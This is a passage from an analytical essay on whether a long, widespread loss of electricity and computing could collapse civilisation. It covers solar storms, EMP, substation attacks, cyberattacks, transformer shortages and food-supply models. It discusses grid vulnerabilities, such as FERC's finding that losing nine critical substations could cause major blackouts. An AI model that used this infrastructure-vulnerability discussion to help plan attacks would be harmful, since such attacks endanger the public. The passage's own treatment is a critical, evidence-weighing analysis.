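| Caesium atomic clock | 1 part in a trillion | About 17 days |

Mobile service would get worse within hours in some places and much later in others. Older networks that need only a steady frequency would last longer.

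In January 2016, an error during the retirement of one GPS satellite made others broadcast a time wrong by about 13 microseconds. Finance Derivative's *GNSS vulnerabilities* describes what appears to be the same accident. It reports eleven hours of errors at police and fire stations, and lost signals at phone masts. A slightly wrong time can be worse than none, because a receiver switches to its own clock when it loses the signal but may follow a wrong time if it receives one.

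The grid needs satellite time less than the phone network does. Generators on the same grid stay in step because the electricity locks them together, so losing the satellite signal would mainly affect instruments that compare distant readings and locate faults. According to ATIS, a telecommunications industry group, large banks have bought their own atomic clocks, partly because American rules require traders to synchronise their clocks. Those rules allow most brokers an error of 50 milliseconds, more than 30,000 times the limit for phone masts, so an ordinary clock can stay within it for a long time.

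### The "digital pandemic" report

Satellite time features heavily in *When digital systems fail* (2026), which the ITU wrote with the UN's disaster risk office and the Paris university Sciences Po. The report draws on a panel of experts and warns of a "digital pandemic", a large, unintended failure that spreads from one digital network to others. It describes three scenarios, whose times and numbers are meant as illustrations rather than predictions.

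In the first scenario, a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 arrives with 16 to 20 hours' warning. Satellite navigation and timing become unreliable within two hours of its arrival, aircraft slow down and banks reject payments. Over the next few hours, currents in long power lines damage transformers and cause blackouts that spread. Data centres then run out of backup power. Replacing each transformer takes 12 to 18 months.

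The second scenario begins with a heatwave. Electricity use reaches 97 percent of the grid's capacity, and short power cuts follow, each too small to raise an alarm. On the third day, data centres begin to fail and several thousand phone masts lose their cooling. Emergency response times then rise by 34 percent, and a payment network used by shops stops settling transactions for 19 hours, according to the account quoted in The Sociable's *‘A digital pandemic is a plausible scenario’* (2026). The public alert system goes offline before anyone declares a crisis.

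In the last scenario, an undersea volcano breaks several internet cables. Banks stop settling payments after 48 hours, and ports work 60 percent more slowly. Clinics that keep their records in distant data centres lose access to them. The region goes back to high-frequency radio and paper documents carried by hand.

The solar storm is mainly a blackout scenario, and the heatwave scenario also starts with a strained grid. Only the broken cables leave the power supply unaffected, and in that scenario people find a fallback, though a slow one. The scenario in which banks reject payments also gives little weight to the atomic clocks that some banks already own.

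According to the report's main statistics, secondary effects cause up to 89 percent of digital disruptions from natural hazards, and up to ten times as many people may be affected as the hazard itself reaches. Both figures come from one article, by Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks (2024), which the report's notes list twice under different details. Its title says that cascades "quintuple" the risk of service disruptions from storms and floods, not of digital failures alone. Both figures are also the highest found, and typical ones would be lower.

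The finding about lost skills matters most for survival. The ITU says that people have let manual methods lapse or stopped testing them, and that these methods would be inadequate in a long, widespread failure, even in the most advanced economies. It gives the example of pilots, who now need special training to fly without satellite navigation. The United Nations is more cautious in its press release *Digital risks* (2026), saying that offline alternatives are "not always available".

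The evidence fits the cautious version better. The Nebraska hospital's staff could still work on paper, and American controllers landed 3,500 aircraft with part of their equipment down. But they only had to do this for hours, days or a few weeks, and they had help from places with working computers. The experts' judgement that manual methods would fail on a larger scale is reasonable, though the report does not test it.

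### Which services can people run by hand?

Waterworks would cope fairly well without computers as long as they had power. In November 2023 hackers took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff disconnected it and ran the pumps by hand, and customers kept their water. Manual operation would be harder for a utility with many remote stations and few staff, and treatment also needs chemicals that someone must order and deliver.

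Food distribution slows but does not stop. After the NotPetya computer virus struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, staff spent about ten days rebuilding 45,000 computers. The chairman later said that manual work had limited the fall in cargo volume to about 20 percent. In June 2025 a cyberattack on United Natural Foods, the main supplier to the American grocery chain Whole Foods, left gaps on shelves, and recovery took about three weeks. Shoppers could buy food elsewhere, but if all distributors failed together, shops would run short of many goods, even though the food would still exist and lorries could still carry it.

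Computers also control some of the machines that preserve food. VandeHei and Allen report that hackers have attacked supermarket refrigerators across Europe and spoiled millions of dollars' worth of food. The power was on, but electricity does not keep food cold if staff cannot override a computer that gives the wrong instructions.

When electronic payments fail, people can use cash or extend credit. In 1970 a dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months. People kept writing cheques, and shopkeepers and publicans, who knew which customers could be trusted to pay, accepted them and passed them on. Strangers in a large city today could not do this as easily, but governments could ration food or let shops sell on credit.

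Hospitals have the weakest fallback. Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock computers and demand payment, killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Other hospitals were still working during those attacks, so a worldwide loss of computing would kill many more, especially among people who need intensive care, complex drugs or quick test results.

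On this evidence, losing the internet and data centres would cause deaths and severe economic damage, but would probably not end civilisation within weeks if the power stayed on. Water supplies could continue, and people could ration and move the food already in warehouses. The danger would grow as spare parts, medicines and fuel ran low, because companies could not easily organise new deliveries without computers. No outage has been long or widespread enough to show how well companies would manage.

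### Running a grid by hand

That judgement depends on the electricity staying on. Ukraine provides the best evidence that people can keep it on without computers. On 23 December 2015 hackers broke into three regional power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks manually for months while they rebuilt their computers.

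A whole national grid would be harder to run this way. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A company with 300 unattended substations would need about 1,260 people who know the equipment to keep one at each site. It could staff the most important sites first and have workers report readings by radio. Operators could also keep more power plants running than they needed, which would waste fuel but make mistakes less dangerous.

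Grid operators can switch to manual methods only once they know that their computers have failed. Before the blackout of August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio power company stopped working, and for well over an hour the operators did not realise that they were missing warnings. Three important power lines failed in that time. A sudden and obvious loss of computing might be safer than an unnoticed one, because staff would switch to manual methods at once.

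Manual control also relies on small computers inside the equipment. Many of the devices that disconnect faulty lines are now digital, and solar farms and batteries need electronics to feed power into the grid. These devices can work without the internet or a distant control room, so a grid could survive the loss of both, though in the weakened state described earlier. If the devices failed everywhere, the power would go out and people would have to restore it without computers. A single fault is unlikely to disable them all, because they come from different makers, run different software and often have no internet connection.

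## Could the loss be worldwide and lasting?

The survival argument works only if something cuts off nearly all electricity, because Cuba and Ukraine show that even a few hours of power a day can keep refilling small reserves. The outage would also have to affect many countries at once, so that nobody could send fuel, generators or crews. And repairs would have to take longer than the reserves last, which is days for hospitals and waterworks and perhaps weeks for food.

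No blackout so far has met all these conditions. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was almost total, but operators restored power within a day because most of the equipment still worked. Hurricane Maria disabled a grid for months, but only on one island. The length of a larger blackout would depend on how hard it is to restart a grid and how long it takes to replace broken equipment.

### Restarting a dead grid

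Most large power stations cannot start without outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls. A black start therefore begins at the few plants that can start alone, usually hydroelectric dams or small gas turbines and diesel engines with their own batteries. Operators send power from one of these along a line to a larger station and start that too.

Operators also reconnect customers in small blocks as they go, because supply and demand must match from second to second. If they connect too many homes at once, the generators slow down and protective equipment disconnects them, so the operators have to start again. Once several small islands of power are steady, operators join them.

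Restarting the grid gets harder as time passes. Popik (2020), of the campaign group Resilient Societies, describes a blackout from Boston to northern Virginia in which every nuclear plant shuts down within two minutes. The plants cannot help with the restart because safety rules require a stable grid. After eight hours in this scenario, backup power has probably run out at about half the substations, so operators can no longer control them remotely. Fuel may also run short. Fitzgerald (2026), in *What if America Went Completely Dark?*, quotes a *New York Times Magazine* article by Christopher Cox, who warns that many utilities need fossil fuels for a black start.

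A fuel shortage is less of a threat to grids with large dams, and Venezuela used its dams to restart its grid in about a week. A badly prepared country might take longer. But if the plants and lines are intact, crews can keep trying, so a failed restart alone is unlikely to keep the power off for months.

### Why transformers take longest to replace

A loss of many months would probably require damage to large transformers. These raise the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances, then lower it near customers. High-voltage units make up less than 3 percent of the transformers in American substations but carry at least 60 percent of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*. About 2,100 of them are very large.

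Manufacturers design most large transformers for a single site, and workers wind the copper by hand. Pereira (2026) of the US Energy Department says in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* that manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design, and that the heaviest weigh about 400 tons. A spare from another substation may therefore not fit, and even one that fits is hard to move.

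In 2010 a buyer usually waited between 5 and 16 months for a high-voltage transformer. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the US president, reported waits of two to four years. In mid-2025 the average was 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. In May 2026 pv magazine USA reported that high-capacity units could take up to four years.

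Buyers spend much of that time in a queue. Patrick Tarver, a broker quoted by Power Magazine, says there is no real shortage and that he can deliver a substation transformer 12 to 14 months after a buyer approves the drawings. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his figure is close to the waits of 2010. In an emergency, a government could move replacements to the front of the queue. Utilities could also reroute power and ration supply through rolling blackouts, so losing a transformer for two years would not necessarily leave its customers without power for that long.

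New American factories will help, including a Siemens Energy plant due to begin production in early 2027 and a larger Hitachi Energy plant due by 2028. In a worldwide loss, however, these factories could not operate until power returned to them and to their suppliers of special steel and copper, which are often abroad.

### How a solar storm reaches a transformer

A solar storm can drive current into transformers across several countries on the same day. It happens in five steps:

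1. The Sun throws out a cloud of electrically charged gas that carries a magnetic field. The cloud takes between most of a day and several days to reach the Earth.
2. The cloud disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives strong, shifting electric currents high in the atmosphere.
3. These currents change the magnetic field at ground level, which creates an electric field along the ground. It is strongest over hard rock that conducts electricity poorly.
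4. Power lines offer an easier path. Current rises from the ground through a transformer at one end of a line, flows along the wires and returns to the ground through a transformer at the other end.
5. Grid electricity reverses direction 50 or 60 times a second, but the storm's current keeps flowing one way for minutes. It pushes the magnetism in the transformer's iron core to one side, until for part of each cycle the core can hold no more.

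The size of the current depends on the strength of the field, the length of the line and the resistance of the whole path:

current = field × length ÷ resistance

A field of 8 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line produces 1,600 volts. If the path has a resistance of 4 ohms, 400 amperes will flow. In a real grid the current divides among many paths.

An overloaded transformer core pulls down the grid's voltage and distorts the current, which can set off protective equipment and black out a region within minutes. Magnetism also leaks from the core and heats the steel around it, which can ruin the transformer if it goes on long enough. A quick blackout may therefore save the transformers by letting them cool.

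### Quebec in 1989 and the storm of May 2024

During a geomagnetic storm in March 1989, protective relays in Quebec disconnected seven devices that helped maintain the grid's voltage, and the grid collapsed in about 90 seconds. Six million people lost power for nine hours. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) says the speed of the collapse probably protected Quebec's transformers. The same storm destroyed a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, where the grid stayed on.

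Quebec was unusually exposed because it sits on hard rock and gets its power over long lines from dams in the north. Its utility has since changed the relay settings and added equipment that blocks the storm current on some lines.

The geomagnetic storm of 10 and 11 May 2024 was the strongest for about two decades, but it caused no major blackout. New Zealand's grid operator switched off some lines as a precaution, and errors in satellite positioning stopped some American farmers from planting.

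That is encouraging, but the 2024 storm was also weaker. Scientists often rank storms by how much they reduce the Earth's magnetic field near the equator. The reduction was a little over 400 nanoteslas in 2024, 589 in 1989 and probably around 900 in 1859, though estimates for 1859 vary widely. The 2024 storm therefore shows that modern grids can handle a severe storm, but no storm as large as the one in 1859 has hit them yet.

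### How likely is another 1859?

In 2012 Pete Riley put the chance of a storm as large as the one in 1859 at 12 percent per decade, in an estimate that has been widely quoted. In 2017 Riley and Jeffrey Love revised this to about 10 percent or 3 percent, depending on which statistical curve they fitted to past storms. David Moriña and colleagues put it between 0.46 and 1.88 percent in 2019. The estimates differ so much because the records contain very few storms of that size.

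Peter Pry, who worked for a US commission on electromagnetic pulse, based a much stronger claim on the highest of these figures. In *The EMP Threat*, his testimony to Congress, Pry (2015) said a risk of 12 percent per decade "virtually guarantees" such a storm in our lifetimes. That risk adds up to about 64 percent over 80 years, while a risk of 1 percent per decade adds up to about 8 percent. Pry also called the Earth "probably overdue" for a storm, but a long quiet period does not make one more likely.

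The best-known damage estimate is less extreme than Pry's claim that a repeat of the 1859 storm would collapse grids all over the planet. At a National Academy of Sciences workshop in 2008, the consultant John Kappenman presented a simulation in which a storm like that of May 1921 damaged or destroyed more than 300 large American transformers and left 130 million people, well under half the US population, without power. The workshop report said full recovery could take four to ten years, but Pry presented this as a nationwide blackout of that length. A 2019 reconstruction by Love and colleagues found the 1859 and 1921 storms similar in size, whereas Pry said the 1859 storm was ten times as powerful.

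NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, concluded in 2012 that a severe storm would cause temporary instability, not widespread transformer damage. It criticised Kappenman's work because nobody outside his company could check the computer code. But *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* points out that NERC had not tested its own model against past storms either. A 2013 report for the insurer Lloyd's took a position between NERC's and Kappenman's. It estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans were at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years.

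Part of the disagreement is about field strength. NERC's standard requires grids to withstand 8 volts per kilometre, adjusted for location. Los Alamos National Laboratory estimated that a storm the size of the one in 1859 would produce 13.6, and another analysis found that a once-in-a-century storm could exceed 21. If the highest figure is right, a line would carry more than two and a half times as much current as it would at the standard's field strength.

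Operators can reduce the danger if they act in time. They can usually see a cloud leave the Sun at least a day before it reaches Earth, but satellites can't measure its magnetic field until 15 to 45 minutes before it arrives. At a Senate hearing in 2016, a senator asked an electricity industry official who would decide to disconnect the transformers, and the official did not know.

Even a very large solar storm would be unlikely to black out the whole world. The electric fields it produces are usually much weaker near the equator than at higher latitudes, and they also depend on the local rock. The Lloyd's report found that the risk of transformer damage was a thousand times greater in some American counties than in others. Canada, Scandinavia and parts of the northern United States are at much greater risk than Indonesia or southern India.

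### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere can also damage a grid through an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), which reaches the ground even though the blast does not. The fast part of the pulse, called E1, lasts less than a millionth of a second. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons out of air molecules, and as the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, they emit an intense burst of radio energy. This burst can produce high voltages in ordinary cables and damage the electronics connected to them. A weaker middle part, E2, resembles lightning.

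The slow part, E3, follows as the explosion pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside. It drives current through long power lines into transformers, much as a solar storm does, although a solar storm has no equivalent of E1. E3 can be stronger than a storm but ends within minutes, whereas a storm can last more than a day.

The main dispute is between the commission that Pry worked for, which Congress set up, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund. The commission used data from Soviet nuclear tests to estimate that E3 could reach 85 volts per kilometre over the United States. EPRI's 2019 study used a lower figure from a government laboratory. A critique in OTH Journal by the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, academic and industry experts, gives that figure as about 35. *Everything I've learned about solar storm risk and EMP attacks* (Said,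 2020) gives it as 24. The commission's field would drive 2.4 to 3.5 times as much current through the same line.

EPRI simulated about a thousand transformers and found that E3 would damage between 3 and 21 of them, scattered across the country. The commission, by contrast, expected catastrophic consequences if large parts of the grid stayed down for long. Metatech, the company Kappenman worked for, calculated in a 2010 study that one explosion would collapse the entire American grid. A grid can collapse without every transformer burning out, so Metatech's result and EPRI's count measure different things.

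The two sides also disagree about E1. The commission reported in 2008 that every control system it tested failed in a simulated pulse. EPRI tested the digital relays that protect power lines and estimated that E1 would damage or disrupt relays at about 5 percent of line ends, or 15 percent in a stronger pulse. It expected regional blackouts but not a long national one. The task force replied that thousands of simultaneous relay failures could spread much further, and that relays damaged by E1 could not protect transformers from the E3 that follows. It added that EPRI studied only one explosion and left out power stations and local distribution.

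EPRI's relay tests are useful evidence, but its transformer results come only from simulations that may assume too low a field. Data from real explosions give some support to the commission's higher field, but do not show how many modern transformers would fail. A regional blackout is likely on either account. A blackout of many months across North America is possible, but neither side has shown that it would follow.

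One nuclear explosion could affect much of a continent, but not the whole world. Causing a worldwide loss this way would require a nuclear war or something close to it.

### The nine-substation warning

Attackers can also damage transformers directly. In March 2014 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on an analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which warned that losing nine American substations could black out the country for weeks or months. FERC's chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, had asked staff to identify the grid's most critical points. The *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* shows that the analysis consisted of two slide presentations, from March and April 2013. Staff modelled how electricity would flow after various combinations of substations failed. They found 30 critical substations, and reportedly concluded that losing different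 sets of nine could bring down all three of the country's main grids. According to E&E News, the analysis assumed a very hot summer day, when grids have the least capacity to spare.

Such software can show which lines overload, but the length of a blackout depends on repairs. The claim that the country would be without power for 18 months comes from an internal memo, which also assumed that attackers destroyed a transformer manufacturer. Senator Lisa Murkowski asked FERC why a summary by its head of external affairs was "significantly more dramatic" than the analysis itself.

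Energy Department officials reviewed the analysis in 2014 to decide whether it should be secret. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) quotes their objection that the analysis assumed the targeted power stations were running at peak output, every safety system failed and nobody could repair the substations. The officials wrote that even then the result would be "islands of power", not a total blackout.

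Their criticism is strong, but it was not an independent test. They relied partly on what FERC staff told them, and some officials wanted to keep the analysis unclassified so they could share it with utilities. The Congressional Research Service says most analysts accept that severe regional blackouts, if not national ones, may be technically possible.

Cox's article revived the argument in August 2026. Nesi's *New York Post* article, *Shockingly vulnerable US power grid could result in 18-month nationwide blackout* (2026), reported Wellinghoff's renewed claim that losing nine substations could black out the entire country. Nesi writes that FERC made its analysis soon after gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, but FERC staff gave their second presentation on 12 April 2013, four days before the attack. Metcalf was out of service for nearly a month, but the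 utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout.

Since 2013, regulators have begun requiring owners to identify and protect their most critical substations, which makes an attack harder, but the wait for a new transformer has grown much longer. Physical attacks could therefore plausibly cause a long regional blackout, especially during a heatwave. A worldwide blackout would require successful attacks in dozens of countries at about the same time.

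### Cyberattack

Hackers can work remotely, and utilities in many countries use the same software. Artificial intelligence has also made skilled hacking cheaper, and in tests some AI models can now break into simulated company networks without human help.

Breaking into a network is much easier than causing lasting physical damage. Attackers who enter a utility's office network still have to reach the separate computers that control equipment and understand how that equipment works. Protective devices, some of them mechanical, may disconnect a machine before lasting damage occurs. Utilities use different equipment, so a method that works at one may fail at another.

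Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, showed that software can cause physical damage. It destroyed 10 to 20 percent of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but its makers had designed it for one kind of installation, and it probably disrupted Iran's enrichment programme only briefly. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 left the equipment behind the switches intact, so crews could restore power the same day.

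A cyberattack could cause blackouts in many countries at once more easily than gunmen could, but the attackers would struggle to keep the power off. Staff could isolate infected computers, rebuild them and run some equipment by hand. Recovery might take weeks if attackers kept returning, or if the computers needed to restart the grid from a total shutdown had also failed. A loss of many months would require widespread physical damage, which no known cyberattack on a grid has caused. AI could shorten the work of adapting an attack to each utility, so past attacks are only a limited guide to future ones.

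### A pandemic that keeps workers away

Unlike the other causes, a pandemic reaches every country without damaging any equipment. But too few people might come to work to run the grid, repair it and supply it with fuel.

For a short time, two people working 84 hours a week each could cover a round-the-clock control-room post that usually takes four or five. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, New York's grid operator housed some of its control-room staff on site to protect them from infection, and power supplies across the world generally held up.

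A much deadlier disease could also keep miners, lorry drivers and repair crews away from work. Power plants would then fail one by one as faults and fuel shortages built up, and operators would have time to ration power and bring in retired staff. The loss would become nearly total only if a large share of essential workers died or stayed away for months, with few replacements.

### Which causes could produce a long loss?

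| Cause | Area affected at once | What would keep the power off | Plausible length of a severe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm as large as 1859 | Parts of many countries, mostly at higher latitudes | Damaged transformers | Hours or days in most places; months or longer in some regions |
| Nuclear explosion at high altitude | Much of a continent | Damaged electronics and transformers | Days to many months; disputed |
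| Physical attack | A region, possibly a country | Damaged transformers | Days to months |
| Cyberattack | Possibly many countries | Failed computers and repeated attacks | Hours to weeks; longer with physical damage |
| Very deadly pandemic | The world | Too few workers | Gradual decline over weeks or months |

These durations are judgements based on the evidence above, not forecasts. A solar storm, an EMP or an attack on transformers could plausibly cause a regional loss lasting several months. A continental loss that long is harder to cause. An EMP is the most likely single cause, though a very large solar storm might come close to causing one in North America or northern Europe.

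A nearly total worldwide loss would take something more extreme, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic far worse than Covid-19, or cyberattacks that destroyed equipment in many countries. Causes could also combine, for example if hackers struck while crews were repairing storm damage. All of this is possible, so the third premise holds as a claim about what *could* happen. But the evidence for a worldwide loss is much weaker than for a regional one, and in most of these cases some countries would still have power and could make transformers for the rest.

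## How many people would die, and would civilisation recover?

The most quoted estimate of deaths from a long blackout is that up to 90 percent of Americans would die within a year of losing the grid. The figure comes from people who worked on the congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse (EMP), and it developed over a series of hearings between 2004 and 2015.

### Where the 90 percent came from

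At a House hearing in July 2004, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett recalled telling Lowell Wood, one of the commissioners, that the technology of a century ago could not support today's population. Wood had replied that the population would "shrink until it could be supported by the technology". At the hearing, Bartlett suggested that this might mean losing two thirds of the population. Wood did not confirm the fraction, but said the continent's population had been almost ten times smaller in the late nineteenth century. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019), which the commission's chairman William Graham wrote with two allies, reprints the exchange.

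The same article quotes Wood telling a Senate hearing in March 2005 that an EMP "might cause the deaths of 90 percent" of Americans. Wood also gave what he called the commission's own estimate for a blackout of more than a year, which was tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more".

In a U.S. House of Representatives transcript from July 2008, Bartlett describes an advance copy of *One Second After*, a novel in which an EMP attack kills 90 percent of Americans within a year and leaves 25,000 people alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." Wood had used the 90 percent figure three years earlier, so it did not originate with the novel.

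Later witnesses disagreed about whose estimates these were. Testimony to a House subcommittee, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2014), attributed the two-thirds estimate to the commission and the 90 percent estimate to "other experts". In written testimony to the Senate, former CIA director James Woolsey (2015) attributed the 90 percent estimate to the commission. At the hearing, according to Power Magazine's *Expert*, Woolsey gave both figures and said the commission's 2008 report dealt with them briefly. Two months before that hearing, Pry had told a House hearing that "up to 9 of 10 Americans" could die.

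*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* looked for the source in 2019 and found neither a published model nor a primary source it could validate. It reports that the commission's chairman gave no estimate of deaths, but cites only the 2004 testimony and misses Graham's answer about the novel. The passage it quotes from the commission's 2008 report says that "many people will die" but gives no number.

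The 90 percent figure is therefore an opinion. Graham and Wood knew a great deal about nuclear weapons and electronics, but they were not experts in food supply or public health. Graham also admitted that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure.

### The argument from the 1880s

Graham did give a reason for the figure. Americans once lived in a way that provided for their own food, and about 30 million people was "probably the range where we could survive as a basically rural economy". The reasoning comes down to one line:

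share who die = 1 − (number the country could support ÷ present population)

If a country of 300 million could support only the 30 million people it had in some past year, 90 percent would die. That share depends almost entirely on which past year is chosen. The table uses a total population of 330 million, the figure Graham and his co-authors gave in 2019.

| Year used as the benchmark | US population then | Implied share who die |
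|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 31 million | 91% |
| 1882, when Edison's Pearl Street station opened | 50 million | 85% |
| 1922 | 110 million | 67% |

Graham's figure of 30 million matches the US population just before the Civil War, not in the 1880s. Wood's "almost a factor of 10" is also too large for the late nineteenth century, because the population was about a sixth of its 2004 level in 1882 and about a quarter in 1900.

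A deeper problem is that the method treats the number of people alive in a given year as the most the country could have fed. In the 1880s the United States exported a large share of its wheat and was still opening new farmland. Its population grew by about half between 1882 and 1900, while horses still pulled the ploughs. The real limit must therefore have been well above 50 million.

In other ways the comparison makes the present look safer than it is. The country now has too few working horses and mules to go straight back to the farming of 1882. Wood relied on this point in 2004 when arguing that, without diesel and electricity, "we would miss the harvest, and we would starve the following winter."

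We can check that prediction against the country's food stocks. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculated how long American stocks would last if every crop died at once. Even if this happened in September, just before the main harvest, they would feed everyone for 21 to 22 months. If it happened in December, they would last almost 70 months. These figures assume a ration of 2,100 kilocalories a day, much less waste, and that people eat the maize and soybeans now meant for livestock and biofuel.

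Richards also assumes that infrastructure is undamaged, but a blackout would disable it. Much of the grain is in the Midwest, far from the largest cities, and someone would have to move it, grind it and cook it. The calculation therefore shows only that if Americans starved in the first winter, the cause would be a failure to deliver food rather than a lack of it.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005), Wood makes a stronger argument that does not depend on the 1880s. Wood says that each service needs the others to recover, so a long enough outage could reach a point where the damage reinforces itself. Past that point, the country might permanently lose the ability to support "any large fraction" of its people.

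Wood's argument, which applies the cascade problem to repair, is serious, but nobody has shown where the point of no return lies. Peter Fonash, a federal telecommunications official at the same hearing, said that two decades of tests and simulations suggested an EMP would seriously disrupt the phone network but that it "will be rapidly restored". Those tests covered telephone equipment, not the grid that powers it, so they address only part of Wood's argument.

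### A model of the food supply

Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such judgements with a calculation in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*. Food deliveries depend on the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, and their model simulates how a shortage of one reduces the others over time. If refineries lack power, for example, lorries run short of fuel and less food reaches the shops.

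Researchers first tested the model on Venezuela's week-long blackout of 2019 and found that it reproduced the observed effects well. They then used it to simulate the United States after a nuclear EMP that removes 60 percent of the grid's capacity, with either a faster or a slower recovery. Food availability drops significantly even with the faster recovery. With the slower one, the calories available fall below half their earlier level.

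The American food supply comes to roughly 3,900 kilocalories per person per day before waste, so half of it would be about 1,950, close to Richards's ration. Most healthy adults could live on that for months if people shared it evenly and wasted little. They would probably not share it evenly, though, and some cities could receive almost nothing even if the national average were 1,950.

The scenario also leaves 40 percent of the grid working, enough to run many pumps, refineries and mills if operators gave them priority, so we can learn little from it about a total loss. A week-long blackout in Venezuela can't confirm the model's predictions for the sixth month either. Still, the 90 percent figure has no model behind it, and this one is the closest substitute. It predicts severe hunger rather than a country with almost no food.

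### Harvests without industry

The other main study, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, is global and looks at farms rather than deliveries. It estimates how a worldwide loss of electricity that stopped industry would affect maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat.

The researchers divided the world's farmland into cells less than ten kilometres across. For each cell they collected the crop yield, the nitrogen and pesticides that farmers applied, the share of land under irrigation, whether farmers used machinery, and the climate and soil. They then fitted this equation separately for each crop:

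ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … 

Each x is one of the conditions, such as kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and each b measures how strongly that condition affects yield. Because the left side is a logarithm, the effects multiply. For wheat, going from the highest nitrogen use to the lowest cuts the yield by 45 percent, and the same change in pesticide use cuts it by 39 percent. With both changes, a field would keep 0.55 × 0.61, or about a third, of its yield. The final step was to put the conditions of a world without industry into the equation.

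In the first year, farmers have no electric or diesel irrigation pumps and only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, from leftover stocks. Tractors still run. The study estimates that the world's accessible tanks hold diesel equivalent to 147 million tonnes of oil, while farming uses about 111 million tonnes a year. That would last about 16 months if farmers got all of it, leaving none for waterworks, hospitals and lorries. From the second year, fuel, fertiliser and pesticides have run out, and the only added nitrogen comes from the manure of working cattle.

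| Crop | Average loss in the first year | Average loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. Losses reach 75 percent in some intensively farmed areas. North America and Oceania end up the worst-hit continents, losing almost 48 percent, and Europe and South America lose about 44 percent.

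Africa's harvests would fall least, by about 26 percent, and the loss would change little after the first year. Many African farmers already use little fertiliser, few pesticides and no tractors, so they have less to lose, but their harvests are small to begin with.

Some features of the study probably lead it to underestimate the losses. It leaves out modern seed varieties for lack of data, and its equation fits low yields poorly, which matters because yields would fall everywhere. It also produces at least one odd result, that rice would yield over 10 percent more without pesticides. More importantly, it estimates yield per hectare and assumes people could still work the same land. At the study's figure of five hectares per animal, American farmers would need about 24 million working cattle for the roughly 120 million hectares they harvest. The country has 92 million cattle, according to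 Richards, but hardly any have been trained for field work.

Even so, losing half the harvest need not kill half the population, because people eat only part of it directly. Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat 55 percent of the world's crop calories, while 36 percent goes to animals and 9 percent to biofuel and other industrial uses. Half a normal harvest would therefore contain almost as many calories as people now eat directly from crops, though they would lose most of their meat and milk. The margin is wider in the United States, where one autumn harvest adds about four years' worth of rationed food, judging by the difference between Richards's September and December figures. Half a harvest would add about two years' worth.

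### Countries that buy their food

Importing countries have no such margin. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the second-year losses to a model of world trade in the same four crops. The model cuts each country's exports in proportion to its harvest, so a country that grows 30 percent less also exports 30 percent less.

Most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports. Wheat imports would typically fall by 20 to 30 percent, but by 40 to 60 percent in some African and European countries. Some places with the most resilient farms would still go hungry because people in their cities eat imported bread. Most countries would keep their usual trading partners. Russia's wheat production would fall less than that of America or central Europe because Russian farmers use less fertiliser.

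The proportional rule is almost certainly too optimistic. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest fell to 52 tonnes, it would still export about 16 under the model, even though it would no longer have enough for its own people. A real government would probably ban exports. The model also assumes that ships, ports and payments work.

Jehn and colleagues ran a second scenario in which smoke from a nuclear war dims the sun. The wheat harvest falls about as much as it does when industry is lost, but the cold disrupts trade more because it ruins crops in the main exporting countries. When the loss of industry and the cold happen together, many countries lose 70 to 100 percent of their food imports. This combined scenario may be the more relevant one, since nuclear war is one of the few events that could cause a nearly worldwide loss of power.

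### Fertiliser, and people who already live without power

In 2008 the nitrogen researcher Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser feeds about 48 percent of the world's people. Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and food, had earlier put the share at about 40 percent. These estimates describe how many fewer people farmers could feed without the fertiliser if diets and farming otherwise stayed much the same. They do not mean that half of humanity would die if the fertiliser factories stopped, because people could eat the grain now fed to livestock, and farmers could plant more beans and return more waste to the soil. Those changes take several seasons, however, and the poorest people would have the least time to adapt.

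Roughly 700 million people live without electricity at home, more than four fifths of them in sub-Saharan Africa, so human survival does not always depend on it. They fetch water from wells and streams and cook on wood or charcoal, and many grow much of their own food.

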